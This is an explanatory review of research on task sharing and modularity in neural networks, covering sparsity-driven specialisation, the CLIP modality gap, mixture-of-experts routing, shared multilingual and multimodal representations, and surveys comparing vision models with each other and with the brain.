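The squared weights add up to 4 in both networks, so ordinary weight decay penalises both equally. The absolute values add up to 4 in the separate network and 5.66 in the mixed one, so a penalty on absolute values, known as an L1 or lasso penalty, favours separation. Researchers use this penalty to make networks sparse because it pushes many weights to zero.

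In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found much the same effect in nonlinear networks. Each network takes two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and computes five results at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It keeps only the last seven bits of each result, so 100 + 60 gives 32. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units that all five tasks can use, and each task has its own seven outputs.

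To find out which tasks a weight serves, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and measure how much each task's outputs change. (For some analyses they use a cheaper estimate based on gradients.) They keep a weight's effect on a task only if it is among the top quarter of effects in that layer. They then convert the effects into shares p₁ to p₅ that add up to 1, and compute

selectivity = (Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

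A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five tasks, 0.375 if it matters equally to only two, and 1 if it matters to only one. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median scores over 30 networks were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the first, second and third hidden layers. A mild L1 penalty raised the second and third to 0.44 and 0.48. With a penalty five times stronger, the third layer reached 0.88, about the score of a weight with 95% of its effect on one task. Doubling that penalty made no further difference. The first layer stayed comparatively unselective throughout.

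In the unpenalised networks, the deepest layer was no more selective than the first, so depth helped separate these tasks only in combination with sparsity. This may be partly because each task has its own outputs. A unit in the last hidden layer can serve a single task by keeping only its weights to that task's outputs, while a unit in the first layer would need its influence to stay confined to that task through two more layers.

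The form of the penalty mattered, as the linear example suggests. At the same strength, a penalty on squared weights produced less selective deep layers than the L1 penalty, and each task depended on far more weights. Shi and colleagues also argue, using a linear approximation, that sparse penalties can isolate the features a task needs only when those features are easy to distinguish from the others. They suggest that this happens mainly in later layers, after earlier ones have transformed the inputs. They present this argument as a possible interpretation, not a theorem about real training.

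### Testing the separate parts

A selectivity score describes weights one at a time, so Shi and colleagues also tested groups of weights. They kept only the weights important to one task and set the rest to zero throughout the network. The reduced network still performed that task well and did worse on the other four. The same pattern appeared with logical rules instead of arithmetic, with pictures of digits instead of binary numbers, and in a small transformer.

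The researchers also connected the parts in new ways. To compute a(a + b), they passed a and b to the addition part, rounded its outputs to 0 or 1, and gave the result to the multiplication part together with a. Another arrangement computed a² and ab separately and then added them. With strong penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate on a(a + b) as the full network, without any retraining. Matching the full network wasn't always difficult, since some full networks got only about 78% of the binary digits right on this rule.

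The result shows that parts that serve different tasks can be reused, much like the motifs in recurrent networks. It doesn't show that the network itself computes a(a + b) in steps, because the researchers supplied the connections. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger.

### Do the five tasks interfere?

In a smaller benchmark with three runs, one network trained on all five rules got 76.4% of the binary digits right, while five separate networks averaged 86.8%. The gap may be due to negative transfer, but two other differences could also explain it. The separate networks together have almost five times as many weights. The joint network also trains on the average of five losses with an unchanged penalty, so each task counts for a fifth as much against the penalty as it would alone.

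A better test kept the size of the network fixed and multiplied one task's loss by five. If the tasks simply competed for weights, this should help that task and hurt the others, but the outcome depended on the task.

| Task with extra weight | Effect on that task | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| ab, or a(a + b) | Better | All better |
| a², or b² | Better | Worse on average |
| a + b | Worse | Worse |

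The effects of ab and a(a + b) are plausible, because computing them uses operations that other rules also use. The result for addition is harder to explain, because extra weight on a task shouldn't make a network worse at that task. Unstable training may be the cause, since these networks were trained with a learning rate 500 times higher than those in the main comparison of penalties.

Shi and colleagues also found that the parts were more specialised when extra weight on a task helped the others than when it hurt them. In these networks, then, separation wasn't a result of interference between tasks. It may even have helped avoid interference, but the experiment can't establish this because it varied the task weights, not the degree of separation.

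### Specialised weights and similar layers

The hidden layers remained similar to one another by CKA even under a strong penalty. Their similarity peaked at moderate penalties and fell only slightly at stronger ones. Similarity between the hidden layers and the outputs rose from 0.42 without a penalty to 0.62 with the strongest one. Activity also became concentrated in fewer directions. The effective number of directions, measured by entropy, fell from about 27 to about 10.

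A network with specialised weights can therefore have similar geometry to one without them. In the linear example, the separate and mixed networks have a CKA of exactly 1, although only the first keeps its tasks in separate units.

However, Shi and colleagues compared layers within the same network, so the result isn't evidence of convergence between networks. They trained 30 networks at each strength, and a natural next step would be to compare these with each other. Sparsity might well make them more alike, because a penalty that ties each feature to its own unit removes much of the freedom to mix units. If so, the same penalty would reduce sharing between tasks and increase convergence between networks.

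### Scarce or spare capacity?

In the clearest experiment on how spare units affect task separation, networks separated their tasks when units were scarce rather than plentiful. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two densely connected modules with adjustable links between them. The network receives two handwritten digits and has to report one of them, depending on whether the two have the same parity (both odd or both even). A natural way to divide the work is for each module to recognise one digit and send the other module only that digit's parity.

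When both modules had access to both digits, specialisation depended most on module size. The modules specialised when a single one had too few units to recognise both digits, but larger modules did not. Specialisation also disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because one digit then predicts the other. This is another effect of relatedness, in this case between the inputs instead of the tasks.

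When each module saw only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of links between modules, which had to be very small. In an earlier version with 100 units per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) measured specialisation in three ways. Two measures rose only once fewer than 1% of the possible links remained, or fewer than 100 out of 10,000 in each direction. The third rose earlier but stayed low until only about 10% remained. A network's wiring can therefore look strongly modular even when its modules barely specialise.

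These results are compatible with the example of conflicting gradients, where one hidden unit was too few for the tasks to separate. For separation, the whole network needs enough capacity for both tasks, but each part has to be too small, or too poorly connected, to do both. An L1 penalty creates a similar shortage by pushing weights toward zero. Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks also fit this pattern, since they still shared motifs when made nearly ten times larger. It's less clear how the face and object networks fit. The fully shared network's small loss of accuracy may mean that its capacity was limited, but Dobs and colleagues didn't vary its width.

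Unrelated demands don't always cause separation. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, a recurrent network had to remember the contents of two independent channels. Its units responded to a mixture of both unless training included an extra objective that pushed two groups of units to carry different information.

### Would more tasks mean more separation?

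Most of these experiments involve two tasks, and Shi and colleagues always use five. They show which tasks separate and under what conditions, but they don't raise the number of tasks step by step while holding relatedness, depth, capacity and sparsity constant. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* comes closer, reporting that recurrent networks become more modular when they learn several tasks, all together or incrementally, than when they learn one. But it compares one task with several, so it doesn't show whether modularity would keep rising from five tasks to fifty.

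Such an experiment is hard to design because capacity can't stay fixed in every sense. With the same 300 units per layer, going from five tasks to fifty leaves a tenth as many units per task, and that scarcity alone might cause separation. Widening the network in proportion keeps the units per task constant but changes its total size. The cleanest design would vary width and the number of tasks independently. The selectivity score would also need adjusting, because a weight that serves two tasks equally scores 0.375 when there are five tasks and 0.49 when there are fifty.

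The choice of tasks could matter more than their number. A network trained only on human faces and household objects may separate them partly because it has no intermediate task. Naming dog breeds requires facial features and is also object recognition, so adding it might make a face system that served one task serve several. A long list of tasks will usually include many such intermediate ones. To test whether they increase sharing, researchers could train some networks on faces, objects and dog breeds and others on faces, objects and printed words, then silence the face units in each.

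## Experiments: networks trained jointly on several modalities or languages

Networks trained jointly on several modalities or languages develop shared features, mostly in their middle layers, even when the inputs are as different as text and images. They also process much of each modality or language separately, and they often perform better when each modality has some weights of its own. These experiments examine one model at a time, so they show sharing within a network but don't test whether different networks converge.

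### Does one modality help another?

In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) trained a shared network on unpaired images and text to predict the next piece of text or image. Each modality had its own input and output layers. They then discarded the text layers and fitted a linear classifier to the image representations. On eight datasets, accuracy was 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points higher than after training on images alone.

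Text helped more when labelled images were scarce. In a version with class labels, average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 45.5% to 51.4% with one labelled image per class, and from 65.8% to 68.5% with four. However, the classifier in these tests was initialized with the average text vector for each class, so the labels connected the two modalities even though individual examples were unpaired. Text about unrelated subjects didn't help.

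The gain makes sense if both modalities depend on the same variables. Suppose 100 photographs each measure a road's width with an error variance of 1. Their average has a variance of 0.01. If 100 written descriptions also measure the width, with an error variance of 4, the best combined estimate has a variance of 1/(100 + 25), or 0.008. For a variable that photographs never show, one description helps more than any number of photographs. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models, but their proof assumes that the learner knows how each observation depends on the shared variables, which a real network has to learn.

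The network seems to have learned some of the correspondence between video and text. On 690 television clips, several units responded in correlated ways to a clip's video and its transcript. These correlations were stronger than in an untrained network and grew during training.

Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether training on images helps with text. In larger models, it is mostly text that helps with images. These models process data as tokens, which are short pieces of text or small patches of an image. Researchers at Meta and Oxford held image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text (*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, 2026). Both image generation and answers to questions about images improved. Adding image-description data also improved image generation, but made text prediction slightly worse. Adding image-generation data did little for question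 answering or text prediction, so the improvements probably weren't just due to longer training.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found that models trained on 20 billion tokens of visual question answering and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images did better at visual questions than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions. They also found that adding 520 billion tokens of mostly visual data to 520 billion tokens of text had little effect on text prediction. Silent video didn't harm text prediction, but captioned images harmed it somewhat, which they suspect was due to the captions' writing style rather than the images.

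Better performance doesn't prove that a model shares knowledge between modalities. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, training on images of a single plain colour improved text prediction more than any other visual data. Compared with training on text alone, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.211, while training on natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075. Plain-colour images contain no information about language, so the benefit must have come from some other effect on training. The researchers used only one random seed, which makes such small differences uncertain.

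The same paper includes a more direct test of sharing. The researchers trained models to describe, answer questions about and generate simple scenes of coloured shapes. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from the generation data but left it in the descriptions and questions, or did the reverse. If a model used a single concept of yellow for every task, learning it in one task should have been enough to use it in the others.

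Colours and shapes didn't transfer between description and generation in either direction, and accuracy fell to the level of a model that had never encountered the concept. Learning to describe spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects did help models generate them. Learning to generate them helped models describe only the number of objects, and only slightly.

The models contained some knowledge that they did not use. When the researchers restored the missing concept and trained further, models that had already generated a colour or shape learned faster to answer questions about it than models that had never encountered it. Park found something similar when adding invented cities to a network's map. After training on one task, the network could be unable to use what it had learned when doing the others.

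### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP consists of one network for images and another for captions. It learns from matching pairs through a contrastive loss, which for image i is

−log( exp(u_i · v_i / T) / Σ exp(u_i · v_j / T) ),

where u_i is the image's vector, v_i is its caption's vector, and the sum runs over all captions v_j in the batch. A similar term compares each caption with all the images. T, the temperature, is a number that the model learns. The loss directly rewards matching vectors for matching pairs, so their similarity in CLIP is not evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis.

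Even so, CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. Researchers call this the *modality gap*. A small example shows why the loss may not close it. Suppose a single angle θ describes what an image shows, and CLIP uses these vectors:

image: (0.8 cos θ, 0.8 sin θ, 0.6)

caption: (0.8 cos θ, 0.8 sin θ, −0.6)

The first two coordinates match exactly, and the third depends only on the modality. The inner product of image i and caption j is

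0.64 cos(θ_i − θ_j) − 0.36.

The −0.36 is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the loss. The factor of 0.64 acts like a higher temperature, which training can offset by lowering T, so this model can reach the same loss as a model without a gap.

This gap also doesn't affect the similarity scores used to compare networks. Centring each modality removes the third coordinate, so the CKA between images and captions is 1. Their mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is also 1, because each image's nearest neighbours among the images correspond to its caption's nearest neighbours among the captions. A modality gap is therefore not evidence that the two modalities have different internal structure.

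Whether the gap matters depends on the use. The model in the example always finds the right caption for an image when it searches only captions, but it can rank other images above that caption when it searches both together. The right caption has an inner product of 0.28 with the image, and any other image within 97 degrees scores higher. If the angles are evenly spread, more than half of the other images rank above the right caption. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) similarly concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy. It finds that the main part of the gap lies along roughly one direction, like the third coordinate here, and that the effect of changing that part depends on how a task uses the vectors.

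Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several proposed causes. The team that first described the gap, in 2022, suggested that each untrained network maps its inputs into a different narrow cone, and that contrastive training preserves the separation. Others blame the loss, mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training, or differences in how much information images and captions contain.

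Some evidence points to the loss, rather than the starting point, as the cause of the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments in which neither the initial weights nor differences between the data types explained CLIP's gap. In other work, moving the two sets of vectors closer together raised the loss at low temperatures. This suggests that the loss can maintain a gap, whereas in the example it only allows one.

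Attempts to close the gap have had mixed results. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, two methods that narrow it after training sometimes made performance worse. Changes to training that reduce it have improved image classification and retrieval, but they also change the representations in other ways. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites evidence that closing the gap mainly helps match images to text, while classification depends more on how evenly the vectors are spread. In *CAFe* (2025), fine-tuning with both contrastive learning and next-word prediction removed the gap, so a network can handle two modalities without it.

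### Do experts specialise by modality?

CLIP processes images and text in separate networks by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the separation between modalities depends more on training. In some layers, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. If the designers don't fix these assignments, the router can learn to send different modalities to separate experts or to the same ones.

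*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large mixture-of-experts model for images and text. Some of its experts handled one modality and others handled both, but the researchers partly chose the degree of specialisation. Their data had 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens, and the router tended to send all the text to one expert, which then ran out of capacity. To prevent this, they added a penalty that sets a minimum number of experts for text. The number of experts used for text closely followed this minimum, but performance hardly changed unless the minimum was too low, so quite different amounts of sharing worked about equally well.

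Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, measured specialisation layer by layer in a model with eight experts per layer. They scored each expert as

1 − H(p),

where p is the share of its tokens that are text and H is the entropy in bits. An expert with equal shares of text and images scores 0, one with 90% text scores 0.53, and one with a single modality scores 1. The average score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in the last layers.

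Tong and colleagues found a different pattern in a model with 256 experts per layer. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more image experts and more mixed ones. One possible reason is that their model received images through a separate encoder already trained on image-text data, whereas Shukor and colleagues' model received nearly raw image patches. Because the encoder had already done much of the visual processing, the early layers may have needed fewer image experts.

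Tong and colleagues also found that largely the same experts were active when the model described images as when it generated them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The tests with missing colours, in a different model, suggest caution about this result, because two tasks can use the same parts of a network without being able to use the same concepts.

### Separate weights or shared ones?

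Researchers can also study sharing by giving each modality its own weights and checking whether the model improves. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used separate weights in almost every layer, but still let text and image tokens exchange information through attention. With 7 billion active weights, the model matched a fully shared one on text and images with 55.8% of the training compute. When speech was added, it matched the shared model's speech performance with 37.2% of the compute. In smaller models with three modalities, sharing weights between any two of them made performance worse.

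These comparisons hold compute constant but not the number of weights. A model with separate weights for each modality can have more weights without using more compute per token, because each token uses only its own modality's weights. For example, Tong and colleagues' model with separate feed-forward layers has 2.3 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in the fully shared version. Some of the advantage may come from this extra capacity rather than from separation.

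*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested which parts of a model benefit from separation. It compared each model trained on two modalities with a model trained on one. The second modality used the simplest data, plain backgrounds or repeated letters, to make the effects easier to detect. Negative numbers in the results are improvements.

| Separate for each modality | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
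|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | About 0 | About 0 |

Full sharing did worse than training on one modality (negative transfer), while partial sharing did better. The results of Liang and colleagues seem to contradict the third row, since their models improved further when each modality also had its own attention weights. But their text and image tokens could still attend to each other, whereas separating attention in the other study also prevented this. Attention between modalities may therefore matter more than whether they share attention weights.

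Comparisons between free routing and a fixed division by modality have had inconsistent results.

| Study | Fixed division | Free routing | Better performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 5 text experts and 27 image experts | One pool of experts | About equal (56.8% and 56.9% accuracy) |
| Shukor and colleagues | Separate text and image feed-forward layers | 8 experts | Free routing |
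| Liang and colleagues | Separate weights in almost every layer | 4 experts | Fixed division, especially for images and speech |
| Tong and colleagues | Separate weights in almost every layer | Many small experts | Free routing |

The number and size of the experts probably explain part of the disagreement. Tong and colleagues found that replacing a few large experts with many small ones improved performance on both text and images, and so did adding more experts. Extra capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' four-expert model stored more weights than their fixed model and still did worse. They attribute this to unstable and unbalanced routing. Mustafa and colleagues' comparison is the most informative about specialisation itself, since it mainly changes what determines how the experts are divided, and that change made almost no difference.

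The order of training also affects how much a network uses each modality. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes models that trained on different amounts of text, up to 800 billion tokens, before an identical phase of joint training. The longer the text-only phase, the less active the image-specific feed-forward layers became and the less the models attended to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness". A model that already predicts text well can often guess an answer from the words alone, so joint training pushes it less to learn from the image.

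### Shared concepts in the middle layers

Networks can represent shared concepts using separate weights, because different weights can write to the same directions in activity space. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for these shared directions in language models. They measured how similar the activity was for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity for sentences that didn't match. Activity was more similar for translations than for this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

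The pattern also held for arithmetic, images and sounds. Activity for "5+3" was more similar to activity for "two plus six" than to activity for sums with other values. Activity for an image was closer to activity for its own caption than to activity for other captions, and the same was true of sounds and their labels. Early and late layers have less room for shared representations because a model has to read specific symbols, such as Chinese characters, and produce them.

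For images, some of this similarity may result from how the models were built. One of the two image models, LLaVA, connects an image encoder to an existing language model, so image representations have to fit a space already learned from text. The other, Chameleon, was trained on both modalities from the start. It was trained to predict the next token, an objective that, unlike CLIP's, doesn't directly reward similar vectors for an image and its caption. Chameleon is therefore better evidence that joint training can produce shared concepts.

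Liang and colleagues' results for a Chameleon model with added speech seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, but both can be true. When Liang and colleagues plotted the model's activity with PCA, text, images and speech formed distinct clusters in all four layers they examined. In the CLIP example, images and captions also form two distant clusters, yet a matching pair has an inner product of 0.28, while pairs at random angles average −0.36. PCA emphasises the large difference between modalities, and Wu and colleagues' baseline subtracts most of it.

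Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use these shared directions by changing activity in the middle layers. They took the difference between a model's activity for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did. When the model had to complete "4=1+", adding the difference between "two" and "three" could make it write 2 instead of 3 and then add another 1, giving the correct equation 4=1+2+1. At the best setting, this worked for more than 90% of sums. These results are stronger evidence of sharing than similarity alone, because concepts from one kind of input can control the response to another.

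The shared representation depends on both what sentences mean and the mix of languages in the training data, so it can favour one language. Wu and colleagues applied a model's final output step to its middle layers to find the word closest to each layer's activity. When Llama-3 processed Chinese, its activity from about layer 17 to layer 31 was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. When Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, didn't clearly favour any language, although it still represented translations similarly.

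Evidence that sharing grows with model size is limited. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If models shared features only because they lacked room for separate ones, larger models should share less. However, differences in training data could explain part of the increase, and Wu and colleagues saw much the same patterns in models with 70 billion weights as in those with 7 or 8 billion.

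## Surveys: do broadly trained models resemble each other and the brain?

Surveys of released models have found that the more capable ones tend to represent images in similar ways. This is evidence of convergence between networks, but only indirect evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, because few surveys can separate the number of training tasks from everything else that makes a model capable.

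### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 networks that process images. They rated each network's ability on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 classification tasks from varied domains. For each task, they fitted a linear classifier to each frozen network's representations. They counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78. If the best network scored 90%, for example, the threshold would be 72%.

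They then grouped the networks by ability and measured the similarity within each group, using the neighbour score with k = 10 on 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. Networks that solved more tasks were more alike. On a two-dimensional map, the strongest networks formed a tight cluster and the weakest were scattered. Width can't explain this, because it doesn't affect the neighbour score's chance level.

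However, the survey counts the tasks a network can solve *after* training, while the hypothesis is about the tasks it trained on. A network trained with one contrastive loss may solve many VTAB tasks without having trained on any of them. Some other cause could make networks both more capable and more alike, and the list of models suggests one:

- 49 were small convolutional networks (ResNet-18s) that all used the same contrastive loss, each with a different set of real or synthetic images.
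- 11 were larger convolutional networks (ResNet-50s), also trained with contrastive learning, nine of them on synthetic images.
- 17 were transformers of various sizes, trained by methods such as classification, masked reconstruction and matching images to captions.
- One was an untrained ResNet-50.

The 49 small networks had the same size, design and loss, so differences in ability must come mostly from the images. A network trained on realistic photographs would probably do better on VTAB and also resemble other networks trained on photographs, however many tasks it had learned. The transformers also share a design. Huh and colleagues count each training example as a constraint, so they could describe better data as more tasks, but then the survey can't distinguish better data from more tasks.

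### Comparing models that differ in one respect

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tried to separate these causes in 162 networks. For each network, they made a table of the similarity between every pair of 22,248 object photographs, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things. They matched each dimension to a counterpart in every other network, averaged the agreement, and used shuffling to correct for chance. The resulting *universality* score is near 1 for a dimension that all the networks share and near 0 for one that matches others only by chance.

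The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same network gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below that ceiling. People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights usually found that the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning. They could find no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. These idiosyncratic dimensions still contributed about as much to a network's similarity structure as the universal ones.

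Mahner and colleagues then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | What was matched | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (64 networks) | Task and images | Not significant |
| Training task (23 networks) | Architecture and images | Large |
| Type of self-supervised learning (10 networks) | Architecture and images | Not significant |
| Images alone, captions or both (9 networks) | Images | Not significant |
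| Smaller or larger ImageNet collection (12 networks) | Architecture | Not significant |
| Source of web images and captions (7 networks) | Architecture and objective | Less variation than in random groups of seven |

Several of these groups are too small to rule out an effect. In the self-supervised comparison, contrastive methods scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others. This is a large difference, but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

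The training-task comparison, which is the most relevant to the hypothesis, used ResNet-50s from Taskonomy, a project that trained each network on a different visual task with the same images. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality. Recognising objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions, and two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise produced the least. All the groups had low average scores, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks, which is what the hypothesis would predict.

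There are two other possible reasons. The Taskonomy networks learned from different images than most of the other models. The score also depends on which networks are in the comparison, and at least 64 of the 162 were trained to classify objects. A network that learned a less common task has fewer potential matches, even if its representation is just as useful. A better test would be to train the same architecture on one, five and ten Taskonomy tasks and compare networks that share no tasks, as Park did with cities.

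Mahner and colleagues found no reliable relation between universality and either model size or ImageNet accuracy. This seems to contradict the 78-model survey, but the two studies may have covered different ranges of ability. ImageNet accuracy was available for 101 models, most of which were probably competent with photographs, whereas the earlier survey included many networks trained on synthetic images. Networks may become more alike as they learn to process photographs, but converge little further once they do it well.

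### Does the choice of test images matter?

Huh and colleagues measured similarity on one collection of photographs, so the result might depend on that choice. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. However, medical images and photographs of aircraft often gave a different ranking of the pairs.

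The training objective mattered most, and architecture and size mattered less. Models trained on images with captions were the most similar to each other, whatever their architecture or training data. Self-supervised models, which learn without labels, had the most consistent similarities across datasets. But these models weren't matched as closely as the groups in Mahner and colleagues' study, and objective and data often varied together. For example, only models trained with captions used the very largest datasets.

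Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models with similar representations have similar accuracy. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, they did, and no two highly accurate models had very different representations. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of models were accurate but had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues, so models can succeed in more than one way. If so, strong models resemble each other on some kinds of image but not on others.

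### Galaxies seen through different telescopes

Astronomy is useful for checking what similar models have in common, because astronomers have measured many of the variables behind the images. *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, compared networks on images and spectra (measurements of how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength) of the same galaxies from several instruments. Similarity between the networks generally rose with model size across the different kinds of data.

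Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in an expanded version of *The Platonic Universe*, tested eleven families of models using similarity scores corrected by shuffling. In 96 comparisons, they tested either whether two larger models from one family were more alike than two smaller ones, or whether a larger model represented the same galaxies more similarly across two instruments than a smaller one did. The neighbour score rose with size in 60 of the 96 comparisons, or 62%, where chance would give 50%. CKA showed no significant trend. The same models appear in several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than 96 independent tests would provide.

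One family, DINOv3, showed the opposite trend, with similarity rising in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Its smaller models had been trained to imitate a single large one. The larger of these "students" were generally more similar to their teacher and less similar to models from other families, even though their representations of galaxies were at least as informative as those of the smaller ones. Without DINOv3, similarity rose in 74% of comparisons, but Borrell and colleagues excluded the family only after seeing that it behaved differently.

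They also fitted linear probes to predict each galaxy's distance (measured by its redshift), its mass in stars and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. The predictions tended to be more accurate for larger models, although only one of the image models had trained mainly on galaxies. Models with more accurate predictions also had higher neighbour scores, both with other models in their family and across instruments. The relation across instruments remained after controlling for model size.

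In a further test on 21 pairs of models, removing the directions that the probes used lowered similarity in every pair, while removing random directions did not. This result links convergence to recovery of the latent variables more directly than the other surveys do. It doesn't show that training on more tasks caused either the convergence or the recovery, because the models also differed in size, data and objective.

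### The brain as a comparison network

Human and animal brains developed without any of the architectures or training methods that models share. Researchers usually compare a model with a brain by showing both the same stimuli and fitting a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's. If X is the model's activity and Y the brain's, they choose the map W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

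where λ limits the size of the weights. They then use W to predict responses to new stimuli. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is often called a brain score.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained DINOv3 models from scratch to vary model size, length of training and type of image separately. They compared the models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Training a model with 7 billion weights raised its average brain score from 0.03 to 0.09. Size made less difference. In a separate comparison, a model with 21 million weights scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107.

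To test whether the type of image matters, they trained three models of the same size with the same method on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the one trained on photographs ended with the highest score and did better in most of the brain regions they examined.

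This also makes the brain a less independent comparison. People take photographs of things that people look at, so training on photographs already gives a model something in common with the brain. Raugel and colleagues used one family of models with one training objective, so their results don't show whether training on more tasks would make models more like the brain.

### Do more tasks bring a model closer to the brain?

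The most direct evidence comes from hearing. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) used sound clips that each had three labels: a word, a speaker and a background sound. They trained two architectures, one with 9 layers and one with 50, to predict each label alone and all three together, using the same clips throughout. They then compared the networks with brain scans of two groups, of 8 and 20 people, listening to 165 natural sounds.

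The 50-layer network trained on all three tasks matched the auditory cortex best overall. It ranked first both in predicting brain responses through a fitted map and in a comparison of similarities between sounds, which needs no map. For the fitted predictions, Tuckute and colleagues chose each network's best layer on separate data, so searching through layers didn't inflate the score.

Networks trained to recognise words or speakers generally best predicted speech-selective responses. Those trained to recognise background sounds, which included music, best predicted responses selective for pitch and music.

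This suggests a simpler explanation for the multitask advantage. Suppose one brain region follows a speech feature, another follows a music feature, and the two features are uncorrelated. A network that represents only the speech feature can explain only one region, or 50% of the variance on average. A network that represents both can explain all of it, even if it keeps them in separate units. Its CKA with the brain would also be higher, at 1 instead of 0.71. More tasks may therefore improve the match by adding features, even if the tasks share nothing. Pooling the activity of the three single-task networks would be a useful control. If the pool did as well as the multitask network, joint training would have added nothing beyond what the separate networks already represent.

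The training sounds mattered as well as the number of tasks. Networks that learned to recognise words or speakers against background noise predicted brain responses better than networks that learned the same task from clean speech. This fits the contravariance principle, since noise makes a task harder without adding another task. It also fits Tuckute and colleagues' explanation that brains have had to cope with noise too.

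Evidence from language is more mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and asked whether models trained on more tasks match the brain better. Much of the evidence concerns instruction tuning, which takes an existing language model and trains it further on many tasks phrased as instructions. They describe the main results as follows:

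- Aw and colleagues evaluated 25 models and found that instruction tuning improved the match by 6% on average.
- Lei and colleagues also found that tuned models did better than their original versions.
- Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they controlled for model size.
- Meek and colleagues tuned models on moral reasoning, a narrower kind of training, and found no consistent improvement.

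López-Cardona and colleagues think the literature generally supports the hypothesis, though they acknowledge that some of it does not. But instruction tuning is a weak test of the hypothesis. Next-word prediction already involves a huge number of tasks, so the tasks added by tuning may rule out few of the remaining representations. Tuning also adds new data, which could explain any benefit instead.

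Model size causes a similar problem. Several studies in the review found that larger language models predict brain activity better, but larger models also give the linear map more inputs. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. After they accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

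### General features or particular tasks?

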